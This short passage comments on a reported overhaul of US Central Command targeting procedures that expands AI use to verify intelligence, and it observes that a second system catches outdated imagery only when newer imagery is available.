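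The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that US Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, although the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility for the strike. Tighter procedures could include any of the system-level changes. Using more AI is a reasonable response to a shortage of analysts, but a second system can catch an outdated image only if it has a newer one for comparison.
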